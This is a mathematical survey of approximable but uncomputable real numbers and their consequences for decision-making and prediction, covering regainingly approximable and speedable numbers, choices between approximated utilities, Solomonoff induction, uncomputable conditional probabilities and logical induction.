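α is not regainingly approximable. If it were, there would be a computable function r such that the running total at stage r(n) was within 2^-n of α for infinitely many n. But when n is large, one of the first n programs halts only after r(n) steps. It can specify the length of p_n in a few symbols, compute r(m) for every m up to the number of programs of at most that length, run for longer than any of these values, and then halt. Its weight is at least 2^-n, so the total at stage r(n) is too low. Yet α is the sum of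 two regainingly approximable numbers, since Hertling's group proved that we can always split the halting programs into two suitable sets. The two approximations both catch up infinitely often, but after some point never at the same stage.

### Small changes and large steps

A number is nearly computable if it is the limit of a computable sequence x_1, x_2, x_3, ... in which, for every computably chosen subsequence, the differences between consecutive terms converge to 0 at a computable rate. For example, in the subsequence x_10, x_100, x_1000, ..., a program can find a point after which consecutive terms never differ by more than a millionth. This does not bound the total remaining error, since a million changes of a millionth can add up to 1.

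*Benign approximations and non-speedability* (Hölzl and Janicki, 2024) constructs a nearly computable number that is uncomputable. The sequence approximating it must jump far enough that no program can compute its rate of convergence. A large jump could violate an earlier requirement that the changes stay small, so the construction divides it into many small jumps and spreads them over later stages.

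Hertling and Janicki showed that sums, products and quotients of nearly computable numbers are nearly computable, and that no nearly computable number is random. Neither α nor μ is nearly computable, because a program can list the places where each has a 1, and any nearly computable number with this property is computable.

Wolfgang Merkle and Titov studied speedable numbers. A left-computable number is speedable if some increasing computable sequence converges to it and infinitely many steps of that sequence each remove at least a fixed positive share of the remaining error. The choice of share makes no difference, because if one sequence removes 1% of the remaining error infinitely often, another removes 99% infinitely often.

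A watcher cannot generally recognise these steps either. If a step removes at least half of the error, the remaining error is at most the size of the step. The watcher can see the size of every step, and the sizes tend to 0. So a program that could pick out infinitely many such steps could compute the number.

Random numbers are never speedable, because the share of the remaining error that each step removes tends to 0. Merkle and Titov asked whether all other left-computable numbers are speedable, and Hölzl and Janicki showed that some are not. They proved that a left-computable, nearly computable number is speedable exactly if it is regainingly approximable, and then constructed one that is not regainingly approximable. This number is not random, but its approximations still have no unusually large steps.

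Every regainingly approximable number is speedable. Hölzl, Janicki and colleagues (2024), in *Randomness versus Superspeedability*, found a class strictly in between, the superspeedable numbers, for which a single sequence has steps that remove shares arbitrarily close to 100%. α belongs to this class. The following left-computable, uncomputable numbers show how the main classes overlap:

| Number | Regainingly approximable | Nearly computable | Speedable | Random |
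|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ | yes | no | yes | no |
| α | no | no | yes | no |
| Hölzl and Janicki's first example | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Hölzl and Janicki's second example | no | yes | no | no |
| Ω | no | no | no | yes |

Nearly computable numbers are not always close to the computable ones in Solovay's ranking. In *Nearly Computable Numbers with Additional Properties*, Hertling and Janicki (2026) take any left-computable number that is neither computable nor random, such as α, and construct a left-computable, nearly computable number that is neither above nor below it in the ranking. Good approximations of one therefore do not in general yield equally good approximations of the other.

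They also construct a nearly computable number that can be written as a difference of two left-computable numbers, but only if both are random. Each of the two is as hard to approach from below as Ω, though their errors nearly cancel. By Joseph Miller's version of the limit theorem for such differences, the ratio of the two errors tends to 1, so the error of the difference becomes negligible compared with either.

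## Choosing between options whose values are only approximated

An agent that maximises expected utility only needs to know which of its options is worth most, not exactly how much each is worth. Whether approximations are enough to identify that option depends on how close the options' values are to each other and on what the agent knows about the errors.

### Computable values

Suppose two options have computable values x and y. The agent can compute both to within 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, until the approximations are farther apart than their errors combined. If x and y differ, this process ends and shows which is larger, but if they are equal, it never ends. Avigad and Brattka quote Borel, who observed in 1912 that enough precision will reveal any difference, but that in general nobody knows in advance whether there is one. Extra information can help the agent recognize a tie.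 For example, if it knows that both values are fractions with denominators of at most 100, then unequal values must differ by at least 1/10,000, so it can declare a tie once it has ruled out a gap that large.

No program can decide, for every pair of computable numbers, whether they are equal. For example, each program p has a computable number y_p, whose decimal digits are 3s while p runs and 4s once it has halted. This number equals 1/3 if and only if p never halts, and no program can decide for every p whether it halts.

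This does not yet show that exact maximisation is impossible, because in a tie either option will do. Suppose that a program M takes programs that approximate two values and never chooses the smaller value. Recall that x_p is 1/2 if p never halts, slightly less if p prints 0, and slightly more if p prints 1. We can write a program r that uses its own text to offer M a choice between a sure 1/2 and an option worth x_r. If M picks the sure 1/2, r prints 1, which makes x_r larger than 1/2. If M picks the other option, r prints 0, which makes x_r smaller than 1/2. Either choice would be wrong, so M never chooses, r runs forever, and x_r is exactly 1/2. Any program that never picks a worse option must therefore fail to choose in some ties.

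M would lose very little by choosing wrongly here. If r halts at step t, x_r differs from 1/2 by only 2^-(t+1), and t is at least the number of steps M took to choose, so the possible loss shrinks the longer M takes to choose.

An agent that accepts a small loss can always choose. An option is ε-optimal if it is worth at most ε less than the best one. To find such an option, the agent computes every value to within ε/2 and takes the option with the highest approximation. The best option's approximation is at most ε/2 too low and the chosen option's is at most ε/2 too high, so the chosen option is worth at most ε less than the best. In the choice involving x_r, an agent with ε = 0.01 only has to run r for eight steps.

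*Extracting efficient exact real number computation from proofs in constructive type theory* (2022) describes a similar test, the ε-test, which programmers use in place of an exact comparison. The test establishes either that x is less than y + ε or that y is less than x + ε. If x and y differ by less than ε, both statements are true, and which one the test returns can depend on the approximations the program received. Two agents with the same utilities can therefore choose differently, although neither loses more than ε.

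### Changing an exact choice

An agent that may change its mind can also maximise exactly. It keeps its current option until it confirms that another is worth more, then permanently discards the current one and switches to an option it has not discarded. With n options, it changes its mind at most n − 1 times. It never discards a best option, so it ends up with one, even if several are tied. But it may not know that its current choice is final.

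Pauly (2009), in *How discontinuous is Computing Nash Equilibria?*, found that choosing the largest of n payoffs is equivalent to reading n endless sequences of numbers, at least one of which is all zeros, and naming one that is all zeros. A nonzero number corresponds to discovering that an option is not the best. We can reject a sequence when a nonzero number appears, but we can never confirm from the sequence alone that none will.

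Crook and Pauly (2021), in *The Weihrauch degree of finding Nash equilibria in multiplayer games*, extended this to games with several players. A single agent's choice is the special case with one player. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. They argue that computability matters more in game theory than in most of mathematics, because a game's solutions are supposed to result from agents' decisions. They proved that finitely many mind changes are enough to find an equilibrium, with a bound that depends on the size of the game. If the equilibrium is unique, a program can compute it with no mind changes.

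An agent can use randomness instead of mind changes. If it tosses a coin to choose between two options, it has at least a 1/2 chance of choosing a best one, and further computation will eventually reveal a wrong guess. For equilibria in general, Crook and Pauly showed that a randomised program can have either a known lower bound on its chance of success or a guarantee that it will detect wrong guesses, but not both.

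### Infinitely many options

With finitely many options, there is always a program that outputs a best one, even if no general method can find that program. There may be no such program if the options form a continuum, such as all the ways to divide a sum of money. Brattka recounts that Daniel Lacombe and Specker each constructed a computable function on the interval from 0 to 1 that reaches its maximum only at uncomputable points. If an agent had to choose a number in this interval and such a function gave its utility, the agent could not compute any best choice.

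The highest value is still computable. Boche, Pohl and Poor (2025) note in *Iterative Optimization of Multidimensional Functions on Turing Machines under Performance Guarantees* that one program can compute the minimum of any computable continuous function on a given box, and the same holds for maxima. A program can also find an ε-optimal point. It computes a grid so fine that no point's value exceeds that of the nearest grid point by more than ε/2, and then chooses an ε/2-optimal point on the grid.

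A point can have nearly the best possible value and still be far from every point that achieves the best value. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) gives conditions under which no program can approximate an optimiser to within a certain fixed distance for every problem of a given kind. A method may still converge to the optimiser in each case, but no program can determine when to stop it with a guaranteed bound on the error. Boche and colleagues describe a simple function that has infinitely many computable minimisers, yet a common method that adjusts one coordinate at a time always converges to an uncomputable one.

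### A sure 0.7 or a ticket worth α

With left-computable values, an agent may be unable to find even an ε-optimal option. Suppose an agent must choose between a sure utility of 0.7 and a ticket for the following lottery. Someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss i, the ticket wins a prize with utility 1 if program p_i ever halts, and nothing otherwise. The first heads comes on toss i with probability 2^-i, so the ticket's expected utility is α.

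The agent computes the running total for α and favours whichever option currently has the higher value. With the invented halting times, the total is 0.6875 from stage 10 and rises to 0.71875 when p_5 halts at stage 1,000,000. The agent therefore favours the sure 0.7 before that stage and the ticket from then on. Because the total never falls, exceeding 0.7 proves that the ticket is better.

Before the switch, the agent has no such proof that the sure 0.7 is better. At stage 10, p_2 and p_5 are still running, and either would lift the total above 0.7 if it halted. The agent could prove the ticket worse by proving that neither will halt. But no method can prove the ticket worse than the sure amount in every case where that amount is above α, because α is not right-computable.

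For the single price of 0.7, the answer is fixed, so some program prints it. But the problem returns if we keep the price fixed and vary the ticket. Suppose a ticket is worth 1 if a program p halts and 0 otherwise, and the alternative is a guaranteed 1/2. To prove that the ticket is worth less, the agent would have to prove that p never halts, and no program can do this for every p that runs forever.

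The reverse holds for a ticket that wins if p_i never halts, which is worth 1 − α. Its estimate starts at 1 and can only fall. An agent choosing between this ticket and a sure 0.3 favours the ticket while the estimate is 0.3125. At stage 1,000,000 the estimate falls to 0.28125, and the agent learns that the sure amount is better. If both options are tickets with left-computable values, the agent may be unable to prove either one better, because the lower estimate may still rise.

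### A rule for switching

The estimates of a limit-computable value can rise and fall. If one option is worth more than every other, its estimate is the highest from some stage on, so an agent that always favours the highest estimate settles on that option. If options tie for the highest value, the agent may never settle. For example, if one option is known to be worth 1/2 and the estimates for the other are 1/2 + 1/4, 1/2 − 1/8, 1/2 + 1/16 and so on, the agent's favourite changes at every stage.

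The agent can avoid this by switching only when another option's estimate exceeds that of its current option by more than ε. From some stage on, every estimate is within ε/4 of its limit, so each switch is to an option worth at least ε/2 more. Since there are only finitely many options, the switching eventually stops. After that, no other option's estimate ever exceeds that of the agent's final choice by more than ε. In the limit, no option is worth over ε more than that choice, so it is ε-optimal.

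Suppose an agent chooses between a sure 0.7 and a ticket worth α, and starts with the sure amount. With ε = 0.01, it switches to the ticket at stage 1,000,000. With ε = 0.02, it never switches and ends up with 0.01875 less than the ticket is worth.

If the values are left-computable and lie between 0 and 1, and the agent's estimates start at 0 or above and never fall, the agent switches fewer than 1/ε times. Each switch takes the agent to an option whose estimate is more than ε higher than that of the option it leaves, so with ε = 0.01 there are at most 99 switches. This does not bound when the last switch occurs. For limit-computable values in general, even the number of switches has no computable bound, because the estimates can cross by more than ε any finite number of times before they settle.

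### What exact maximisation costs

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the arithmetical hierarchy to measure how much harder exact maximisation is. The paper studies AIXI, an idealised learning agent, but the argument applies to any choice between finitely many options. A question is in Σ2 if we can write it as "there is an m such that, for all n, a computable test succeeds", and in Π2 if "for all" comes first. It is in Δ2 if we can write it both ways, and then a trial-and-error procedure can answer it.

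Their lemma on comparisons states that if two options A and B have limit-computable values, whether A is worth more than B is a Σ2 question. A is worth more exactly when there is a positive fraction d and a stage after which the estimate for A always exceeds the estimate for B by more than d. Whether A is worth at least as much as B is a Π2 question. This holds exactly when, for every positive fraction d and every stage, there is a later stage at which the estimate for A plus d exceeds the estimate for B. More generally, for values in Δn at any level n, the first question is in Σn and the second is in Πn.

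If the agent ranks its options in advance and breaks ties in favour of the higher-ranked one, it must choose the option that is worth more than every option ranked above it and at least as much as every option ranked below it. The first condition is a Σn question and the second is a Πn question, so the choice is in Δ(n+1), one level above the values. With computable values, trial and error is enough. With limit-computable values, the agent may need an oracle that decides whether a program halts on every input.

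A simplified version of one of Leike and Hutter's constructions shows that this extra level can be necessary. Let f be a program that takes a positive whole number as input. Someone again tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss i, the ticket wins a prize of utility 1 provided that f halts on input i. The ticket is worth 1 if f halts on every input and less than 1 otherwise. An agent that chooses between the ticket and a sure utility of 1, and takes the ticket in a tie, will therefore take the ticket exactly when f halts on every input. No trial-and-error procedure can make this choice correctly for every f.

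This example depends on how the agent breaks ties, since an agent that always took the sure 1 would also maximise exactly. But no tie-breaking rule makes trial and error sufficient for all limit-computable values. Let G be any trial-and-error procedure, and suppose it must choose between a sure 1/2 and an option whose estimated values depend on G's own behaviour. At each stage, let c be the stage at which G last changed its choice, or 1 if it has not changed yet. The estimate is 1/2 + 2^-c if G currently chooses the sure amount and 1/2 − 2^-c if it chooses the other option. If G settles, it settles on the worse option. If it keeps changing, c grows without limit, so the estimates converge to 1/2 and G never settles, even though the options are equally good.

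With ε = 0.01, the switching rule stops after at most seven switches in this case, because the estimates are then too close to 1/2 to trigger another. Leike and Hutter proved that, in general, an ε-optimal choice is on the same level of the arithmetical hierarchy as the values. They consider testing for exact ties a waste of resources if the agent does not mind a slightly worse option.

### A choice with a deadline

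If the agent must make a single choice by a certain stage, convergence guarantees nothing about that choice. With any deadline from stage 10 to stage 999,999, an agent that follows its current estimate takes the sure 0.7 and loses 0.01875.

The estimate is also a questionable guide. At stage 10, the ticket could be worth anything from 0.6875, if neither p_2 nor p_5 halts, to 0.96875, if both do. The agent could lose at most 0.0125 by taking the ticket, but up to 0.26875 by taking the sure amount. An agent minimising its largest possible loss would therefore take the ticket, even though the ticket's current estimate is lower than the sure amount. An agent maximising expected utility would need probabilities that p_2 and p_5 halt, which the convergence of the estimates does not provide.

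No program can compute a sufficient deadline for every choice. Suppose one could, so that the option with the highest estimate at the deadline was always worth at most 1/4 less than the best option. An agent could then use it to choose between a sure 1/2 and a ticket worth 1 if the program p halts and 0 otherwise. The wrong option is worth 1/2 less than the right one, so the agent would take the ticket exactly when p halts, and its choices would solve the halting problem.

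For the same reason, no program can compute a bound on the remaining loss that shrinks to 0 in every case. If one could, the agent could wait until the bound fell below 1/4, and that stage would be a sufficient deadline. Some bounds are computable. For example, an agent that takes the sure 0.7 over a ticket worth at most 1 loses at most 0.3. But further computation does not always bring such bounds close to the true loss.

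### A choice that may be revised

If the agent can switch options at any time and only the option it finally keeps matters, the switching rule guarantees a loss of at most ε. However, the agent generally cannot know when it has reached its final option. If it must stop switching at some point, it faces a deadline again.

The guarantee matters less if the options pay an income while the agent holds them. Suppose each option pays its value at every stage, and the agent discounts income by 0.1% per stage. In the example, the agent switches to the ticket, the better option, at stage 1,000,000, but the stages from then on carry less than 10^-434 of the total weight.

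Without discounting, the agent loses 0.01875 at each of the first 999,999 stages, about 18,750 in total. The total loss is finite, but no computable bound covers every such choice. In the choice between the halting ticket and the sure 1/2, an agent that holds the sure amount until p halts loses 1/2 per stage, so a computable bound on its total loss would also give a computable bound on the time p can take to halt.

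### An endless series of choices

If the agent faces the same choice repeatedly, the switching rule makes all but finitely many of its decisions ε-optimal, so its average loss eventually falls below any number larger than ε. In the example, an agent that chooses once per stage makes 999,999 wrong choices and then only right ones. Its average loss falls below 0.001 after about 18.75 million choices. No program can compute in general how long this takes.

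The agent can also let ε shrink over time. Leike and Hutter point out that it can do so at any computable rate, so that its loss tends to 0. It may then switch forever between tied options, which doesn't reduce its utility unless the switching itself does. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike notes that guarantees of this kind are weak because they don't constrain any finite number of steps, so an agent can be arbitrarily lazy at first and still satisfy them. This fits poorly with discounting, which gives the early steps the most weight.

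If each choice is new, the agent's losses need not even tend to 0 on average. Suppose the k-th choice is between a sure 1/2 and a ticket worth 1 if the program p_k halts and 0 otherwise, and the agent is a program that always answers. It must choose wrongly infinitely often, because if it made only finitely many errors, we could correct them by hand and so solve the halting problem.

We can make the errors frequent by repeating each question in a block at least as long as all earlier blocks together. A program can compute the agent's most frequent answer in each block, so this answer must be wrong in infinitely many blocks. At least half the answers in each of those blocks are wrong, so by the end of the block, at least a quarter of all answers so far are wrong. Each wrong answer loses 1/2, so the average loss is 1/8 or more infinitely often, even though the agent's estimate for each ticket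 converges to its true value.

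## Probabilities that can be approximated but not computed

In the choice between a sure 0.7 and a ticket worth α, the probabilities came from a fair coin, and only the prize depended on which programs halt. In some theories of rational belief, the probabilities themselves are uncomputable. The best-known example is Ray Solomonoff's 1964 method for predicting the next bit of a binary sequence from the bits so far.

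### Solomonoff's prior

A probability measure assigns each finite string x the probability μ(x) that an infinite binary sequence begins with x. The empty string has probability 1, and μ(x) = μ(x0) + μ(x1), because a sequence that begins with x continues with either 0 or 1. After x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is μ(x1)/μ(x). For example, if every bit is a fair coin flip, each string of n bits has probability 2^-n, and the probability that the next bit is 1 is 1/2.

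Solomonoff wanted a predictor that eventually recognises any pattern a program could generate. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument that no program can do this. Suppose a program reads the bits so far and outputs a fraction as its probability that the next bit is 1. We build a sequence by always adding the bit that the program considers less likely, or 0 if it considers both equally likely. The sequence is computable because we can generate it by running the program, but the program never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2.

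An average of all computable measures, each with a positive weight, would recognise every such pattern, so by Putnam's argument it is not computable. Computing it fails because no program can list all the computable measures without including faulty programs, which get stuck on some strings. Solomonoff's prior, in the form Leonid Levin later made rigorous, includes the faulty programs too.

Take a universal machine that reads its program one bit at a time and prints bits as it goes, without ever erasing any. Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x if coin flips supply the program:

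M(x) = the sum of 2^-|p| over all programs p that print x,

where p ends at the last bit the machine reads before it completes x. Some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything more. They count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so these two can add up to less than M(x). M is therefore a semimeasure, a function that gives the empty string at most 1 and gives each x at least as much as x0 and x1 together.

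M is also a weighted average of all left-computable semimeasures, which include the computable measures. So if a computable measure μ has weight w in this average, M(x) is at least w × μ(x) for every x. This inequality makes M a good predictor. If μ gives probability 1 to a single computable sequence, then M gives every beginning of that sequence probability at least w. That probability is the product of the probabilities M gives to the successive bits, and the product would fall to 0 if infinitely many of them were below 0.99, or any other fixed number less than 1. So M's probability for the correct next bit tends to 1.

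M is therefore not computable. If it were, a program could compute M(x1)/M(x) and round it to two decimals, and the rounded predictions would be nearly correct from some point on for every computable sequence. Putnam's argument shows that no program can do this.

### A quotient that can rise and fall

We can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^-|p| whenever a program p finishes printing x, as Leike describes. The total never falls, so M is left-computable. But predicting the next bit requires the quotient M(x1)/M(x), and the estimates of its numerator and denominator both rise, so the estimated quotient can rise or fall.

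For an invented example, suppose that only five programs print a certain string x:

| Stage | Event | Total for x | Total for x1 | Estimated probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A program of weight 1/16 prints x1 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1 |
| 20 | A program of weight 1/16 prints x0 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/2 |
| 300 | A program of weight 1/8 prints x1 | 1/4 | 3/16 | 3/4 |
| 5,000 | A program of weight 1/8 prints x0 | 3/8 | 3/16 | 1/2 |
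| 70,000 | A program of weight 1/8 prints x | 1/2 | 3/16 | 3/8 |

The last program never prints another bit, so the final probabilities are 3/8 for a 1, 3/8 for a 0, and 1/4 for the output stopping. Someone watching the programs run cannot in general know that the last one will never print again. If it did print a 1, the estimated probability of a 1 would rise to 5/8.

M(x) is positive for every x, so the quotient converges and the conditional version of M is limit-computable. Sterkenburg has a simple proof that it is not left-computable. Suppose a program could confirm that the probability of a 1 is above 1/2 whenever this is true. We write ones until the program confirms this for the next bit, then write a 0, and repeat. Each run of ones ends, because an endless run would make the sequence computable, and M would eventually give the next 1 a probability above 1/2. The resulting sequence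 is also computable, but M gives a probability above 1/2 to the wrong bit infinitely often, which contradicts its success on computable sequences.

The conditional version is not right-computable either. If it were, M would be right-computable too, because M is the conditional probability given no data. Since M is also left-computable, it would then be computable, which it is not.

### Four versions of the prior

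Either of two changes to M removes the missing probability. The first is to rescale the predictions at every step so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 1. In the example, both become 1/2. The second is to discard all programs that print only finitely many bits, which leaves the measure mixture. This mixture gives the empty string a probability below 1, but dividing by a constant corrects this.

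Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, placed all four versions in the arithmetical hierarchy. Each entry concerns a single procedure that must handle every string:

| Version | Probability of a string | Probability of a continuation |
|---|---|---|
| M | left-computable, not computable | limit-computable, neither left- nor right-computable |
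| M, rescaled at every step | limit-computable, neither left- nor right-computable | the same |
| Measure mixture | Π2, not limit-computable | one level above limit-computable (Δ3), neither Σ2 nor Π2 |
| Measure mixture, divided by a constant | Δ3, neither Σ2 nor Π2 | the same |

The rescaled version of M loses the lower bounds that M has. A probability measure that is left-computable for all strings is computable, because the probabilities of all strings of length n add up to 1, so lower bounds on all but one of them give an upper bound on the remaining one. A semimeasure can be left-computable without being computable because its probabilities can add up to less than 1 by an unknown amount.

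The measure mixture is harder to approximate because we can't establish that a program will print infinitely many bits by running it for a finite time. We can approximate it with two nested limits, as with τ, the sum of the weights of the programs that halt on every input. For each n, we add up M over all continuations of x by n bits. A program can approximate this sum from below, and as n grows, the sum converges from above to the value of the measure mixture at x.

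Leike and Hutter built a special universal machine to show that one limit is not always enough. A program consisting of i ones and a zero makes the machine print i ones and a zero and then run f_i, the i-th program that takes a whole number as input, on 1, 2, 3 and so on, printing another 0 each time f_i halts. All other programs come in pairs of equal weight whose outputs are mirror images, with zeros and ones swapped. These pairs contribute equally to the probabilities of the string of i ones and a zero and its mirror image. The measure mixture therefore gives the string exactly 2^-(i+1) more probability than its mirror image if f_i halts on every input, and gives the two equal probability otherwise. If a computable sequence converged to each of these probabilities, trial and error could determine which programs halt on every input, which is known to be impossible. The negative results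 for both versions of the measure mixture hold for specific machines like this one.

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal is useless in practice if an ordinary machine cannot approximate it, so an ideal predictor should at least be limit-computable. M and its rescaled version meet this standard, but the measure mixture does not.

### More computing time and more data

Two processes bring an agent's predictions closer to the truth, and they have very different guarantees. In the first, the agent keeps its data x fixed and computes for longer, so its estimate of M's prediction converges to M's actual prediction. In the second, we imagine that the agent has M's exact predictions and receives ever more data, so these predictions converge to the true probabilities.

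The first process has no computable rate of convergence. If a program could compute, for every x and n, a stage from which the total for x is within 2^-n of M(x), then M would be computable, which it is not.

The second process has a finite bound on its total error. A predictor's loss at each step is −log2 of the probability it gave to the bit that came next. Sterkenburg shows that on every sequence, the total loss of an average M exceeds that of any predictor μ in it by at most −log2 w, where w is the weight of μ. This follows from M(x) ≥ w × μ(x).

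Suppose a computable sequence has weight 2^-20. The predictor that gives each correct bit a probability of 1 has no loss, so M loses at most 20 bits over the infinite sequence. Each time M gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less, it loses at least one bit, so this happens at most 20 times. M gives the correct bit a probability of 0.99 or less at most 1,379 times.

If the data are random and come from a computable measure μ, the average extra loss at each step is at least a fixed multiple of the squared difference between the two predictions (by Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory). This gives the bound

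Σ_t E[(M(1 | x_<t) − μ(1 | x_<t))²] ≤ ½ ln(1/w),

where x_<t is the data before step t and E is the average over data drawn from μ. With w = 2^-20, the expected squared errors of all steps together add up to at most 6.94. Leike and Hutter cite a related bound on the number of wrong guesses. If a predictor that knows μ makes E errors, Solomonoff's makes at most E plus a term that grows like the square root of E.

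These bounds limit the total error but don't determine when the errors occur. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) notes that the probability M gives to the wrong bit falls more slowly than any computable function with a finite sum. To see why, take one such function, 1/(2t²), and a random sequence that first departs from a given computable sequence at step t with that probability. The corresponding semimeasure is computable, so it has some weight in M. M therefore gives the wrong bit at step t a probability of at least a constant times 1/t², even for a sequence as simple as 0000....

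A real agent needs more data and more computing time at once, and must decide how long to compute before each prediction. Sterkenburg points out that if a program can make these decisions, the whole procedure is computable and no longer succeeds universally. If no program can make them, the agent cannot carry out the procedure.

Putnam's construction illustrates the size of the loss. If the agent runs the approximation for 2^t stages before predicting bit t, or follows any other computable schedule, then there is a computable sequence in which the agent assigns each next bit a probability of at most 1/2. On the same sequence, M's probability for the next bit tends to 1, so from some step on, the agent's approximation is always off by at least 0.49. Each prediction would come arbitrarily close to M's if the agent computed long enough, but the time needed eventually exceeds what the schedule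 allows.

### When a computable prior has uncomputable consequences

M is uncomputable from the start, but an agent can also begin with computable probabilities and be unable to compute what to believe after an observation.

*Conditional probabilities and van Lambalgen theorem revisited* (2016) describes a simple case using an increasing computable sequence of fractions with an uncomputable limit, such as the running totals q_n, which converge to α. In this case, x is uniform between 0 and 1, and if x lies in the nth strip, between 2^-n and 2^-(n−1), then y is uniform between q_n and 1. A program can compute the probability of any small rectangle of pairs (x, y) to any precision, because the values of x that require a late term of the sequence have very little total probability. But as x approaches 0, the distribution of y approaches the uniform distribution between α and 1, whose density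 is 1/(1 − α). The paper takes this limit as the conditional distribution at x = 0. With the invented halting times, the density is 3.2 in the tenth strip and about 3.56 from the millionth strip on, and someone who has seen only the early strips does not know about the increase.

This problem affects a single value of x, which occurs with probability zero. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, proved that it can affect typical observations too. They constructed two random quantities with a computable joint distribution. No program computes the conditional distribution of one given the other, even if the program is allowed to fail on a set of observations with probability zero.

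Their construction hides the halting times of programs in a random number:

1. Choose a program p_i with probability 4 × 5^-i.
2. Print the binary digits of x one at a time. To print digit n, run p_i for n steps.
3. If p_i halts at exactly step n, make digit n a 1 with probability 1/3. Otherwise, flip a fair coin.

Anyone can carry this out, so the joint distribution of i and x is computable. Now suppose that someone sees x and wants the probability that p_i was the chosen program. If p_i never halts, the density of x is 1 everywhere. If it halts at step n, the density is 4/3 where digit n is 0 and 2/3 where it is 1. Multiply these densities by 3 to get a digit a_i, which is 3 if p_i never halts and 2 or 4 if it does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that p_1 was chosen is

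(a_1/5) / (a_1/5 + a_2/25 + a_3/125 + ...).

Suppose p_1 is a plain endless loop, so a_1 = 3. If no other program halts, the probability is 0.6/0.75 = 0.8, the same as before the observation. If p_2 halts, the probability is about 0.76 or 0.85, depending on one digit of x. So the correct belief about a program whose behaviour is obvious depends on the behaviour of all the others.

Someone who could compute this probability could work out the denominator, whose base-5 digits are all 2, 3 or 4. They could then read off its digits one by one, as with Specker's sum in base 6, and each digit shows whether a program halts. If a program could compute the probability for almost every x, we could give it random digits and solve the halting problem with probability 1. A program could also solve it without randomness by trying all possible strings of flips until strings with more than half the total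 probability gave the same answer.

Ackerman and colleagues show that a machine with a halting oracle can compute the conditional distribution for almost every x. For a typical computable x, a program without an oracle can therefore produce approximations that converge to the distribution, though in general at no computable rate. They also smooth the construction so that the conditional probabilities vary continuously but remain uncomputable.

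Conditioning remains computable in many ordinary cases. If the observation takes one of a discrete set of values, each with positive probability, an agent can divide one computable probability by another. Unlike the two rising totals for M, both probabilities have known error bounds, so the agent can bound the error of the quotient. Conditioning is also computable if the agent can compute suitable conditional densities and apply Bayes' rule.

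Independent measurement noise also helps if its density is bounded and computable. Suppose the agent sees x plus a small random error. The density of each reading is then the noise density averaged over the possible values of x, which a program can compute. In the construction with halting times, a program that halts at step n produces stripes of width 2^-n in the density of x. Noise blurs the finest stripes, so programs that halt very late no longer affect the result much. An agent whose instruments have such noise does not face the problem, though it may still need an impractical amount of computation.

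### Beliefs about mathematics

An agent may also be uncertain about facts that follow from what it already knows, such as whether a given program halts. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises the probabilities each day. The algorithm must meet a criterion based on a stock market.

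Each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The algorithm's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell the share that day. Meanwhile, a separate process goes through all proofs. The criterion is roughly that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy and limited possible losses can make unlimited profits from these prices (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*).

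Suppose p_3 halts, so the axioms prove the sentence "p_3 halts", but a share in that sentence still costs 50 cents every day. A trader who waits for the proof can then buy a share each day and gain 50 cents on each, so the price must tend to $1. If the price of an undecided sentence kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60, so its price must settle too. Every sentence therefore has a limiting probability.

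The limiting probabilities are not computable, even though each day's probabilities are. Suppose a program could compute the limiting probability of any sentence to within 1/4. We could then write a program r that uses it to estimate the probability of the sentence "r prints 1", then prints 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. If r prints 1, the axioms prove the sentence, because they can prove the result of any finite computation. The sentence's limiting probability is then 1, so r would have printed 0. If r prints 0, the axioms refute the sentence, so its limiting probability is 0 and r would have printed 1. Both cases are contradictory, so no program can compute these limits. The daily probabilities converge to the limits, but no computable rate of convergence can hold for all sentences, because we could use it to compute the limits.

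The criterion also allows any finite number of bad prices. An algorithm could give absurd probabilities for a million days and still satisfy it, because a trader can make only a limited profit in that time. The criterion therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent with a deadline will have good probabilities in time.

The algorithm can converge slowly on some sentences and still have useful beliefs about many others. *Logical Induction* shows that it learns patterns among sentences, often long before it could check them individually, as long as a polynomial-time program can generate the pattern. If the truth values look random, it learns their frequency, so if about a tenth of the sentences are true, it comes to give each a probability of about 0.1. Its limiting probabilities also strictly dominate Solomonoff's prior M. For sentences about an unspecified sequence of bits, they give every string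 at least a fixed fraction of the probability M gives it, but no fixed fraction works in the other direction.

### Neth's dilemma

Solomonoff's method has two well-known problems. M is uncomputable, and it depends on the choice of universal machine, so people who choose different machines start with different predictions. The method's defenders usually answer that agents can use computable approximations of M, and that the differences in predictions disappear with enough data. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that these answers conflict, because computable approximations do not always come to agree.

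We can construct two approximations that never agree. Let the first agent approximate M on some computable schedule, and let z be the computable sequence that Putnam's method produces from that agent's predictions. The second agent uses a prior that gives 99% of its weight to z and 1% to M. This is also a Solomonoff prior, since a suitable universal machine generates it. The second agent approximates the M part on the same schedule. If the data are z, the first agent gives the next bit a probability of at most 1/2 at every step, while the second always gives it at least 0.99. If both agents could use the exact values of their priors, their probabilities for the next bit would tend to 1.

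A defender can therefore keep the approximations and give up the guarantee of agreement, so that the choice of machine remains a lasting source of disagreement, or keep the guarantee and accept that it holds only for predictors that no program can compute. Even then, agreement is guaranteed only with probability 1 on data from a computable measure, and Sterkenburg notes that for any two Solomonoff priors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other.

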